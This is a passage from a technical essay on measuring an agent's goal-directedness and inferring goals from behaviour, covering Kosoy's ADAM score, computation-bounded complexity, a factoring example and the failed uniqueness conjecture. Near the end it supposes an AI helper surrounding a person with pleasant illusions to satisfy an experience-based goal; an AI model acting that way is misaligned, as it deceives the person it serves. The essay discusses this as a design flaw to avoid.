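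*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that real agents are never exactly optimal for any nontrivial reward, so it suggests drawing a tolerance at random and then a policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the best. Orseau and colleagues also allow for mistakes by using agents that are almost optimal. Kosoy's score needs no separate tolerance because it uses the policy's own performance as the cut-off, but this is also why it included no penalty for specifying the pattern goal's number of slips. If we make all 41 tolerances equally likely for the 40 presses, the pattern goal's contribution is the 6.2 bits we found by spreading the prior over cut-offs.

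Whether a mistake belongs in the goal matters most for people, who make many mistakes. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that irrational behaviour shouldn't be treated as a basic fact about human preferences, because people tend to change their behaviour when they learn it is irrational, unless the matter is too minor to be worth the effort. A policy includes these reactions. If the safecracker would open safe 37 after someone pointed out the error, a goal that leaves out safe 37 fails to explain the correction, while the goal of opening every safe explains it without any extra bits.

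## Why the cost of computation has to be counted

The safecracker's goal led by nearly 3,000 bits because the environment prior contained the combinations and the net score didn't subtract their length. On the 40-press machine, where the prior provided no useful information, the pattern goal never led by much more than 5 bits. Both results are typical, because description length doesn't account for how long a program runs, and a short program with unlimited time can compute the best policy from the goal and the prior.

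### Ranking every policy

Suppose there are finitely many policies, and a program can calculate each one's expected utility exactly. The program can list the policies from best to worst on the intended goal U, breaking ties alphabetically. Anyone who has U, the environment prior ζ and a policy's place in the list can find the policy.

The place of π is at most the number of policies that do at least as well as π, which is the size of B. Writing it down takes about log₂|B| bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. So

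$$K(\pi)\;\le\;K(U)+K(\zeta)+\log_2|B|+\text{overhead}$$

With a uniform baseline, the intended goal leads the history-indicator goal by K(π) − K(U) − log₂|B|. Substituting the inequality gives

$$\text{lead}\;\le\;K(\zeta)+\text{overhead}$$

The overhead is the fixed length of the ranking program plus the bits needed to specify how many digits the place in the ranking has. With 40 presses there are about 40 possible digit counts, so specifying one takes about 5.3 bits, roughly the lead we found. With a million presses it takes 20 bits, and doubling the number of presses adds only one more bit. The hundred safes are also within the limit, since their combinations add about 3,000 bits to the prior and the lead was 2,988 bits.

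The problem is worse with a simplicity baseline. The best policy comes first in the list, so its description needs no place number. "The best policy for U under ζ" takes K(U) + K(ζ) + c bits, where c is the length of the ranking program. The baseline gives this policy a probability of at least about 2 to the minus the length of this description. Since the best policy does at least as well as any other, it belongs to B whatever π is. The agency term is therefore at most about K(U) + K(ζ) + c, and the net score at most K(ζ) + c. If we also subtract the prior's length, as ADAM does, no policy can score more than about c bits on any goal, whether it is a grandmaster's or a stuck button's.

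Kosoy saw in 2020 that naming the goal and the prior is enough to describe the best policy. This argument starts from that problem, but it isn't hers.

A reader of Kosoy's 2023 article applied the same idea to the 22,000-bit limit on the ADAM score of a machine with 1,000 internal states. They proposed replacing the table that describes the machine with a program that tries every machine of that size and imitates the best one. Stating the size takes about 10 bits, and the goal's length cancels, so the limit would fall to little more than the length of the search program. Kosoy replied that no program can carry out this test, because ADAM's environment priors aren't computable.

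### A prior that no program can compute

ADAM uses a **Solomonoff prior**, which treats every program in some language as a hypothesis about how the world responds and gives shorter programs more weight. Calculating its probabilities exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output rather than run forever, and no program can decide that in general. The prior therefore makes the ranking impossible to compute, but ADAM subtracts only a few bits for it because specifying the prior only requires naming the language.

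The version of ADAM discussed here is the largest value of A − K(U,M) over all goals U and machines M, where A is the description length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties of this measure and calls them easy to check. One is that AIXI has an infinite score. AIXI is an ideal agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. Ordinary planning calculates the best action from known probabilities, and Hutter replaces these with a universal prior, assuming only that the environment comes from some computable distribution. AIXI is optimal by definition, so only equally good policies can match it. If none of those is computable, none has a finite description, and the score is infinite. (This requires a demanding goal. With a constant goal, "always yes" is as good as AIXI.)

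A computable policy π can't score above K(π), up to a constant. The policies that do as well as π include π itself, so the simplest of them can't be more complex than π.

Some computable policies come close to this ceiling. To find one, take a goal and machine for which no computable policy is optimal. Only finitely many policies have descriptions of n bits or less, so one of them does best. Some computable policy beats it, because a long enough table can copy AIXI for as many steps as we like. Let π be the simplest policy that beats every policy of n bits or less. Any policy that does at least as well as π also beats them, so the simplest such policy takes K(π) bits. The score of π therefore falls short of the ceiling by at most K(U,M), which stays the same as n grows.

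The remaining property is that changing the reference language changes the score by at most a constant, because it changes each description length by at most a constant and ADAM already takes the best result over every machine M. Shane Legg and Hutter's older measure of intelligence lacks this property. It averages a policy's performance over all computable environments, weighted by a Solomonoff prior for one fixed machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the resulting ranking is entirely subjective, and that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, AIXI might repeat one action forever because its prior makes it expect any other action to lead to hell. Such a policy scores close to zero under ADAM because it can be described in a few bits.

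An uncomputable prior allows high scores, but a computable policy near the ceiling must contain thousands of bits that no shorter program could work out, however long it ran. Knowing how to play perfect chess adds almost nothing to the score, because a short program would eventually work it out, even though that would take more computation than anyone has.

### A short program with an enormous search

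Another reader of the 2023 article turned this into an objection. A program could approximate AIXI by brute force for some goal. It would consist of the search procedure, the goal and a setting that determines how long it searches. The setting can be a huge number with a short description, such as a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out its value at 4. The program would then pursue its goal almost as well as any computable policy could.

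Suppose the search procedure takes 1,000 bits, the goal takes 1,000,000 bits and the setting takes 10 bits, so the policy takes 1,001,010 bits. The reader considered two cases, because the best-scoring goal might not be the one in the program.

- If the best-scoring goal takes at least 999,000 bits, the score is at most 1,001,010 − 999,000 = 2,010 bits, because the policy can't score more than its own length minus the goal's.
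- If the best-scoring goal is shorter, put it into the same search procedure in place of the original goal. The new program takes 1,010 bits more than the goal. If it serves that goal at least as well as the original program does, the score is at most 1,010 bits.

The second case assumes that searching for a goal serves that goal better than searching for something else. This seems reasonable, but the reader didn't prove it. The reader admitted that the assumption may fail for some goals but thought one could choose goals for which it holds. If it holds, a nearly perfect agent would have an ADAM score of about 2,000 bits, however elaborate its goal.

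AIXI's infinite score is consistent with this. Every computable policy falls short of AIXI, and ADAM depends on how much information it would take to close more of the gap, even if the remaining gap is far too small for anyone to notice.

Kosoy replied that the point is important and that she was well aware of it, which is why she expects the unbounded version of ADAM to be only a toy model. She said a more realistic version would use a complexity measure that includes computation, and referred to the one in her 2020 note.

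### Five costs

In that measure, a program writes out a circuit, and the circuit then chooses the actions. At each step it takes its internal state and the latest observation and produces a new state and an action. Kosoy counts five costs:

1. the length of the program
2. the size of the circuit, which represents the computing time per step
3. the depth of the circuit or the number of bits in its internal state, whichever is greater, which represents working memory
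4. the time the program takes to write the circuit
5. the memory the program needs to write it

The resources used to write the circuit correspond to those used to train a system, and the resources used to run it correspond to those needed to use the system afterwards. **Resource-bounded complexity**, which Kosoy writes as C, is a weighted sum of the five resources, with the two times entering as logarithms. The weight on description length is normally set to 1.

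The logarithms put search and storage on the same scale. A brute-force search over n unknown bits takes about 2ⁿ steps. The base-2 logarithm of 2ⁿ is n, so with a weight of 1, the search counts as much as writing the n bits into the program. Without the logarithm, a computation of a million steps would count as much as a million bits of stored information, although a laptop finishes it in a moment.

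Description length trades off against running time at the same rate when searching among programs. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes a universal solver whose running time is at most 2^ℓ times that of the best special-purpose solver, where ℓ is the special-purpose solver's length in bits. The universal solver saves up to ℓ bits of description and adds at most ℓ to the base-2 logarithm of running time.

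Counting time also removes the advantage of the ranked list. To rank 2⁴⁰ policies, a program has to evaluate them all, which adds at least 40 bits, and 40 bits are enough to store any one of them. In general, a table that specifies one policy is as long as the logarithm of the number of policies. There might still be a faster way to find the best policy, but some goals may not have one, and those goals can have a large lead.

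Kosoy's 2020 definition gives a policy an intelligence of at least g if, for some goal and prior, every policy that does as well has

$$C(\pi')\;\ge\;C(U)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g$$

Here ζ₀ is a default prior that favours environments with low C, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is supposed to measure how complicated the chosen prior ζ is. The divergence seems to be the wrong way round. Suppose ζ gives a probability of 99% to one contrived environment and divides the remaining 1% as ζ₀ would. Every environment gets at least a hundredth of its default probability, so the divergence is at most log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, no matter how complicated the contrived environment is. That environment could punish any departure from a list of 5,000 switch settings, and following the list would look intelligent with almost no penalty for the complicated prior. Reversing the divergence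 would raise the penalty to about the number of bits needed to describe the environment. ADAM avoids the problem by subtracting the description length of the machine that defines the prior.

### Factoring whatever number appears

Suppose a machine displays the product of two large primes, and the controller has to answer with one of the factors. The answer must divide the number and must be neither 1 nor the number itself. This goal is short to state and easy to check, since checking takes only one division.

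Finding the factors of a large number can take far more computation than checking them. No one had factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old series of factoring challenges, until Weis did so on 19 September 2026 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). Anyone can check his two 135-digit factors by multiplying them, which takes about 2¹⁸ operations. Finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 30 years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). If each processor did ten trillion operations a second, that is about 2⁷³ operations.

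We assume the controller's program starts from scratch with each number, and we count only its length and running time. We measure both in bits, adding 1 bit for each doubling of time. We invented the program lengths in the table. The number field sieve is the standard method for factoring numbers of this size, and we calculated its time for million-bit numbers with the usual formula.

| Task and method | Program length | Time, 896-bit number | Total | Time, million-bit number | Total |
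|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an answer | 50 | 18 | 68 | 38 | 88 |
| Factor by trying every odd number | 60 | 465 | 525 | 500,040 | 500,100 |
| Factor with the number field sieve | 5,000 | 73 | 5,073 | 1,390 | 6,390 |

Measured by description length alone, factoring is only 10 bits more complex than checking, because the program that tries every odd number is short. When computation time is also counted, the least complex method in the table comes to 525 bits for 896-bit numbers and the goal comes to 68 bits, so the goal's net score is 457 bits. For million-bit numbers, the net score is about 6,300 bits.

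Storing the answers helps only when there are very few of them. It takes less to store a single 448-bit factor than to find it by trying every odd number, but two stored factors already take 896 bits. A controller that has to handle any number it might see would need an astronomically long table.

For a policy that always finds a factor, every policy that does as well must also be able to factor. If we replace the agency term by the cost of the cheapest such policy, as the 2020 definition does, then

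$$\text{net score}(\pi,U)\;=\;\min_{\pi'\in B}C(\pi')-C(U)\;=\;\text{cost of solving}-\text{cost of stating}$$

where stating the goal includes evaluating it.

The intended goal also beats the history-indicator goal by this amount if the indicator scores about zero, which happens only when checking the policy's exact answers takes as much computation as producing them. Suppose the controller gives whichever factor its method finds first, and nobody can tell which one that is without running the method. Evaluating the indicator then takes about as much computation as factoring, and the two amounts cancel as before.

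Suppose instead that the controller always gives the smaller factor. An observer can check this with one division and one comparison, without running the policy. The indicator is equivalent to the goal "give the smaller factor", whose penalty is only a few bits larger than the original goal's, so the indicator also scores about 450 bits. Counting computation leaves the indicator with a high score here, but that is less of a problem because the goal is no longer contrived.

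### What we know about the cost of solving

The table lists how much computation known methods need, but the definition uses the method that needs the least, even if nobody has found it yet. Discovering a better method would lower our estimate of the controller's score even if the controller behaved exactly as before. Such discoveries do happen. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor numbers used as 1,024-bit keys.

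A much larger improvement is possible in principle. Shor's algorithm can factor in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has built. In November 2026, an AI laboratory was rumoured to have found a way to make factoring far easier on ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) noted on 30 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented. If the number of steps grew as the cube of the length, the time for a million-bit number would count as about 60 bits instead of 1,390.

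The P versus NP problem asks whether every answer that can be checked in polynomial time can also be found in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, which would mean that solving is sometimes much harder than checking, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in November 2026 of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that factoring is hard, because factoring might be one of the easier problems. The safest conclusion is that the factoring goal scores at most what the table implies.

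### What a bounded version still lacks

Someone has to choose how many bits to count for each doubling of computing time. At 1 bit per doubling, the method with the lowest total for factoring an 896-bit number is to try every odd number, which would take about 2⁴⁶⁵ steps, more than any conceivable computer could finish. At 20 bits per doubling, that method totals 9,360 bits and the sieve totals 6,460, so the sieve becomes the better method and the goal's net score rises from 457 bits to about 6,050.

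At a low price, almost any feasible computation also has a small cost. A machine that did 10¹⁸ operations a second for ten years would do about 2⁸⁸ operations, which cost 88 bits at a price of 1. Changing the programming language might make a larger difference than that. Kosoy left the prices open in 2020, although she thought that raising them could lower a policy's score by no more than a constant. If so, an agent that counts as very intelligent at low prices would still count as very intelligent at high ones.

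Measuring the complexity is also a problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions research linking the difficulty of computing time-bounded description lengths to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two primes seems to be. Roughly, if such functions exist, no efficient program can reliably tell whether an object has a short description that runs quickly. The factoring goal scores high because factoring seems hard, and the same kind of hardness would make scores hard to calculate.

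The bounded version also needs a suitable environment prior. Kosoy notes that limiting the running time of the programs in a Solomonoff prior typically leads to agents that are computable but still hopelessly slow. *Speed priors* give low probability to anything that takes long to compute, but the version in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* is not computable in polynomial time, though it is in doubly exponential time. An agent can plan efficiently if its prior covers only worlds with a small number of states. Such priors usually don't favour simple worlds, can't represent anything as complicated as the real one, and assume that every mistake can be reversed.

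Kosoy hopes to find a **frugal universal prior**, which would cover a rich range of worlds and still allow efficient planning. This probably requires a new language for describing environments, since she suspects that time limits added to ordinary programs fit badly with the way programs combine. One candidate language builds large decision problems out of smaller ones, either side by side or on different time scales, so that the time to find the optimal policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description. She later commented on the article that she had some preliminary results, but that the problem of finding such languages was "still very much open".

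This aim may conflict with the score. If an agent can find the best policy in polynomial time, solving a problem takes only slightly more bits than stating it, at least when the price of memory is low. For a description of a million bits and a planning method that takes the cube of its length, the time adds only 60 bits at a price of 1. The limit from the ranked list would then apply again, with 60 bits added. The conflict is less severe if efficient planning finds only nearly optimal policies, because improving on those could still take many more bits. But a bounded score would then depend on the last small improvements in performance, much as unbounded ADAM does.

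## How far the winning goal is pinned down

Several goals can beat the history-indicator goal, and the agency term may not distinguish between them. The agency term depends only on B, the set of baseline policies that do at least as well as π. Two goals with the same B get the same agency term even if they rank the policies outside B differently, so their scores can differ only through their description lengths.

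Suppose the controller matches the pattern on all 40 presses. Its owner may want as many matches as possible, or may care only whether all 40 match. For both goals, B contains only the perfect policy, so the agency term is 40 bits under a uniform baseline. The same is true of any goal that gives every press positive weight, even if press 17 counts double.

The difference matters to anyone trying to help. Suppose a helper can arrange either 39 matches for certain or an even chance of 40 matches or none. An owner who wants as many matches as possible would choose the 39, while one who cares only about a complete set of 40 would take the even chance.

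Watching the policy for longer doesn't break this tie. Over a million presses, a perfect policy scores a million bits on both goals, and the net scores still differ only by the few bits by which one description is shorter. Changing the programming language can reverse that gap. If an interpreter takes c bits in each direction, the change can lengthen one description by c bits and shorten the other by c, so only a lead of more than 2c bits is certain to survive it. With 500-bit interpreters, that threshold is 1,000 bits, and two goals that can each be stated in a sentence will rarely differ by that much. A 10-bit lead, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 under Kosoy's rule, may therefore reflect little more than the choice of language.

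Mistakes break some of these ties. The table shows what happens if the controller slips on press 17.

| Goal | Policies that do at least as well | g (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 presses must match | All 2⁴⁰ | 0 |
| Press 17 counts double | 782 | 30.4 |
| Every press counts the same | 41 | 34.6 |
| Press 17 counts half | 2 | 39.0 |

The slip is some evidence that press 17 mattered less. But halving its weight gains only 4.4 bits, and naming the press takes 5.3 bits, so equal weights still have the higher net score. A forced choice would be more informative. If the controller could match press 17 or press 18 but not both, its choice would show which mattered more, even if it made no mistakes.

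### The uniqueness conjecture

One reason to hope that a very capable agent's goal is nearly unique is that the agent is forced to make many trade-offs. A policy that is ideal under the Solomonoff prior has to settle a vast range of them, because the prior covers every computable environment.

Kosoy takes up the question in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She fixes the environment prior and varies only the goal, which gives a simpler relative of ADAM:

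$$A_0(\pi)=\sup_U\Big(\min_{\pi'\in B}K(\pi')-K(U)\Big)$$

The policy's candidate goals are those that reach or come close to this maximum. If the environment prior stays the same, changing the language used to measure description lengths changes A₀ by at most a constant, but the winning goal may still change. Kosoy doubts that the winning goal is stable for arbitrary policies, since there is no canonical goal to ascribe to a rock. She expects it to be stable only for agentic policies, in the limit where A₀ becomes very large.

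To simplify further, she considered policies for which A₀ is infinite and assumed that each is AIXI for some computable goal, meaning the best possible policy for that goal under the Solomonoff prior. Even then she expected some freedom in the goal, because small changes in reward that happen a bounded number of times might not affect the best policy. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable goals, the goals are **locally equivalent**.

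This means that for any complete history, we can find an opening stretch of it such that, for every history y that begins in the same way,

$$U_1(y)=\alpha\,U_2(y)+\beta,\qquad \alpha>0$$

Once enough has happened, the two goals differ only in their units and their zero point. The numbers α and β can differ between openings. For example, suppose one goal gives a point for each warm reading, with later points worth less so that the total stays finite. A second goal does the same but doubles all the points if the heater was on in the first hour. After the first hour the goals differ only in scale, so they are locally equivalent, although the second gives an extra reason to switch the heater on at the start.

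### Two counterexamples

A reader asked whether one could slightly change a goal in situations far from any the best policy reaches, without changing which policy is best. In Go, for example, an odd position might be worth −1.01 instead of −1 without changing the best policy.

Kosoy agreed that this sort of change refutes the conjecture as stated, and gave a simple version in which the goal becomes worth 0 on every history that follows some action the ideal policy never takes. Goals here range from 0 to 1, so the change can't make the action more attractive, and the policy is still ideal. But the new goal is constant after that action, and if the old one isn't, no positive scaling makes them equal. The policy also specifies what to do after the action, but those instructions don't affect its expected utility, so they needn't be good.

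She suggested four possible repairs:

1. Allow only goals that depend on observations and not on actions.
2. Use strictly instrumental rewards, which depend, roughly, on what could still happen from the agent's current situation.
3. Compare the goals only on histories that the policy itself can produce.
4. Require the policy to be ideal even after actions it would never take.

Kosoy warned that the third might not be enough for a helper, presumably because a helper will do things the person wouldn't. She also saw no clear way to extend the fourth to agents with finite scores.

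Another reader found a counterexample to the first repair. An agent can go left or right, and each observation is good or bad. Let k be the number of good observations before the first bad one. Under one goal the outcome is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and under the other it is worth 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. Under both, it is worth 1 if every observation is good.

The reader chose a prior that gives a probability of ¾ to a world where going left always brings a good observation and going right always brings a bad one. If the agent has gone left n times, never gone right, and seen only good observations, that probability is still at least ¾.

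On the first goal, going left has at least a ¾ chance of extending the run, which at least halves the shortfall from a perfect 1, so its expected shortfall is at most ¾ × ½ + ¼ = ⅝ of 2⁻ⁿ. Going right has at least a ¾ chance of ending the run at n, so its expected shortfall is at least ¾ of 2⁻ⁿ. On the second goal, the expected shortfall is at most ½ of 3⁻ⁿ for going left and at least ¾ of 3⁻ⁿ for going right. So always going left is best for both goals.

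But the goals aren't locally equivalent. If the run ends after n good observations, the first goal falls short of 1 by 2⁻ⁿ and the second by 3⁻ⁿ. Near the history in which every observation is good, α would have to equal (3/2)ⁿ for every large n, which is impossible.

These goals can also lead to different choices. Suppose a helper can offer either a run of exactly one good observation or a 60% chance of an endless run, with no good observations otherwise. Under the first goal, the certain run is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.6, so the gamble is better. Under the second, the certain run is worth 0.67 and the gamble still 0.6, so the certain run is better.

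The third repair also fails here. An agent that always goes left may still receive a bad observation in another world the prior covers, so its own policy can produce the histories that distinguish the goals.

The reader pointed out a weakness in the example. Always going left is a very simple policy, so A₀ is at most a constant, whereas Kosoy was interested in policies for which A₀ is infinite. Her formal statement omitted that condition. The reader suspected that adding it back wouldn't make the conjecture true, but thought it would be hard to construct a counterexample with an uncomputable policy.

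Kosoy has since marked the original conjecture as false and noted that other versions might be true, but nobody appears to have published a proof of one. Her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists new results in several other parts of the programme but none on this question.

For some purposes we don't need a unique goal. In a 2020 note, Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough with respect to two different pairs of goal and prior, any ideal policy for the second pair would be almost ideal for the first. Optimising the wrong goal would then do little harm. She offered this against Stuart Armstrong's thesis that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone. Neither counterexample contradicts the conjecture, because in each the two goals share an ideal policy. But Kosoy later said she thought the formal statement was false, though an alternative might work.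 Sharing an ideal policy is also less reassuring when a helper has options that the original agent lacked.

### Goals and beliefs together

There is a further ambiguity if the observer also has to infer the environment prior. Expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so behaviour depends only on the products. A homeowner who will pay up to 1 unit for fire insurance may think a fire has a 1% chance of happening and would cost them 100 units, or a 2% chance and would cost 50.

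A helper who believes the chance of a loss is 2% will decide differently depending on how large a loss it infers. If it infers a loss of 100 units, it should value the insurance at 2 and buy it at a price of 1.5. If it infers a loss of 50, it should value the insurance at only 1 and decline.

Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product of the goal and the prior. This is enough if the helper adopts both as a pair, because two pairs with the same product on every history lead to the same decisions, whatever the helper observes later. It is not enough if the helper combines the person's goal with somebody else's beliefs.

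Kosoy's alignment criterion in the same article fits this well. An aligned AI maximises the user's goal according to the user's beliefs. It can still do better than the user by starting from the same beliefs and gathering more evidence. The simplest version of her protocol infers only the goal, but she describes a refinement that also infers the user's prior.

### When the agent is imperfect

People's agency scores are finite. In her outline of PreDCA, Kosoy suspected that a finite score leaves the goal somewhat ambiguous. She thought one could probably settle it arbitrarily, or perhaps by a risk-averse method.

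An arbitrary choice between tied goals is harmless if they would lead a helper to do much the same things, but otherwise it might matter a great deal. Suppose goals A and B are tied, and the helper has two plans. The first plan is worth 0.9 on A and 0.4 on B, while the second is worth 0.5 on A and 0.8 on B. The helper will follow the first plan if it picks A and the second if it picks B. A risk-averse helper could instead compare the plans' worst cases and choose the second, which is worth at least 0.5 on either goal.

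This comparison assumes the goals share a common scale, which we can't infer from the behaviour. If we halve the first goal's values, its agency term stays the same. But the first plan is now worth 0.45 under the first goal and 0.4 under the second, while the second plan is worth 0.25 and 0.8, so the risk-averse choice switches to the first plan. A risk-averse method therefore needs a rule for putting goals on the same scale, such as rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

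*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), an independent adaptation of PreDCA, keeps Kosoy's rule of inference but applies it to an AI that learns a model of the world and searches for actions. The AI would estimate its operator's policy from everything in the model, including what it has learned about psychology and other people, and then calculate a probability for each goal. The proposal drops much of the physicalist theory and includes a working example with very few goals, policies and environments.

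The post argues that the rule should work even for people who are irrational in many ways, because a lower agency term will explain their irrationality better than exceptions written into the goal. This is plausible for irregular mistakes, but with a uniform baseline the rule will probably treat a systematic bias, such as always putting off unpleasant tasks, as part of the goal.

The right weighting of the two halves of the score is also uncertain. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests that a bit of agency probably shouldn't count the same as a bit of description length, and that one could find the best weighting by testing on simple agents. In the 40-press example with the slip on press 17, the "every tenth" goal scores highest if each bit of agency counts for between 0.42 and 1.55 bits of description. Below that range, simply pressing "yes" scores higher, and above it the history-indicator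 goal does. The post also suggests letting high agency terms count in a goal's favour only up to a point, because people are capable but not perfect. This would count against the history-indicator goal.

Description length becomes harder to interpret when the AI learns its own concepts. A goal that is simple in those concepts may seem bizarre to a person, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* warns that a preference for short descriptions could favour such goals. It leaves open which prior over goals to use and how to recognise a good one. It also considers that people may not be even approximately maximising anything they would endorse, in which case the rule would return a simple goal whose best outcome the person would reject. The post considers this less likely than a close approximation to what the person wants, but treats it as something to test.

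A critic of PreDCA had a related worry. People share so many systematic habits that even a very good method might mistake a civilisation's quirks for its values, and an AI that acted on those quirks could have awful effects.

Kosoy often hears the objection that humans don't have utility functions. She answers that questions about which AI we should build already assume that we have values and can choose according to them. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people turn out to consist of several agents, or to have preferences that shift over time, the theory may need extending, but she would rather understand the simple case first. This seems a reasonable way to do research, but it leaves open how precise a person's goal is. What a helper with unusual powers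 does might depend on details of the goal that are as vague as the edge of the sun.

The inference also fails if the true goal isn't among the candidates. Kosoy and Appel's theory, which Kosoy now calls Formal Computational Realism, originally excluded goals under which running more computations could make things worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove this restriction. This lets the AI consider goals that many people probably have, but it doesn't help the AI choose between goals that fit equally well.

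### Doing better than the person

Kosoy uses the word **superimitation** for pursuing another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does. She points out that inferring the goal doesn't guarantee this. The inference is presumably exact only in the limit where the agent already acts optimally, which leaves nothing to improve. When the agent acts less than optimally, there is room to help, but errors in the inferred goal may cancel the benefit.

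Suppose the owner of the 40-press machine wants every press to match the pattern but gets four wrong. If the mistakes are irregular, the helper infers the pattern goal and makes all 40 presses correctly. If the mistakes fall on every tenth press and the baseline is uniform, the helper infers a goal that includes the mistakes, repeats them, and gets 36 matches, the same as the owner.

Kosoy therefore looks for an advantage the helper could have even if the person does as well as they can. One possibility is to give the helper more actions and observations than the person has. We could translate each one into an action or observation the person might have had, and then apply the person's goal to the translated history. But an AI having the apparent experience of someone enjoying themselves is not the same as that person enjoying themselves.

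Alternatively, the two could act side by side, with the helper watching everything the person sees and does. But if the goal is about what the person observes, the helper may do best by surrounding them with pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how a real AI could observe a person so completely. Kosoy hopes that a better way of defining goals over the world would deal with the problems of goals about experiences, but she still finds these approaches disappointing. The AI's advantage should come from better thinking as well as from better senses and more ways to act.

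Kosoy prefers to give the helper a better computer. Her agents can run programs on an internal computer, where starting a program counts as an action and its output counts as an observation. The helper could run the same programs faster than the person, or run some that the person can't run at all. Kosoy expects the mathematics to need a limit in which both can run every computation, though they approach that limit at different speeds. The person's behaviour could then determine the goal in the limit, while the helper would be ahead at every stage before it.

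Suppose someone factors every number of up to 100 digits they are given and gives up on anything longer. They may want to factor all numbers, or only those of up to 100 digits. If no policy their computer can run would factor the longer ones, the two goals have almost the same agency term. The first goal's description is perhaps 10 bits shorter because it doesn't mention a limit. A helper that can factor 200-digit numbers can do more than the person only on the longer numbers, where the two goals differ, so its usefulness depends on those 10 bits.

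There may be more evidence, because a policy also includes how the person would react to results that their own computer would never produce. If the person would use the factors of a 200-digit number, and the prior gives some probability to their seeing those factors, the broader goal gets a higher agency term. The AI would have to infer this reaction from its model of the person, since nobody has ever observed it.
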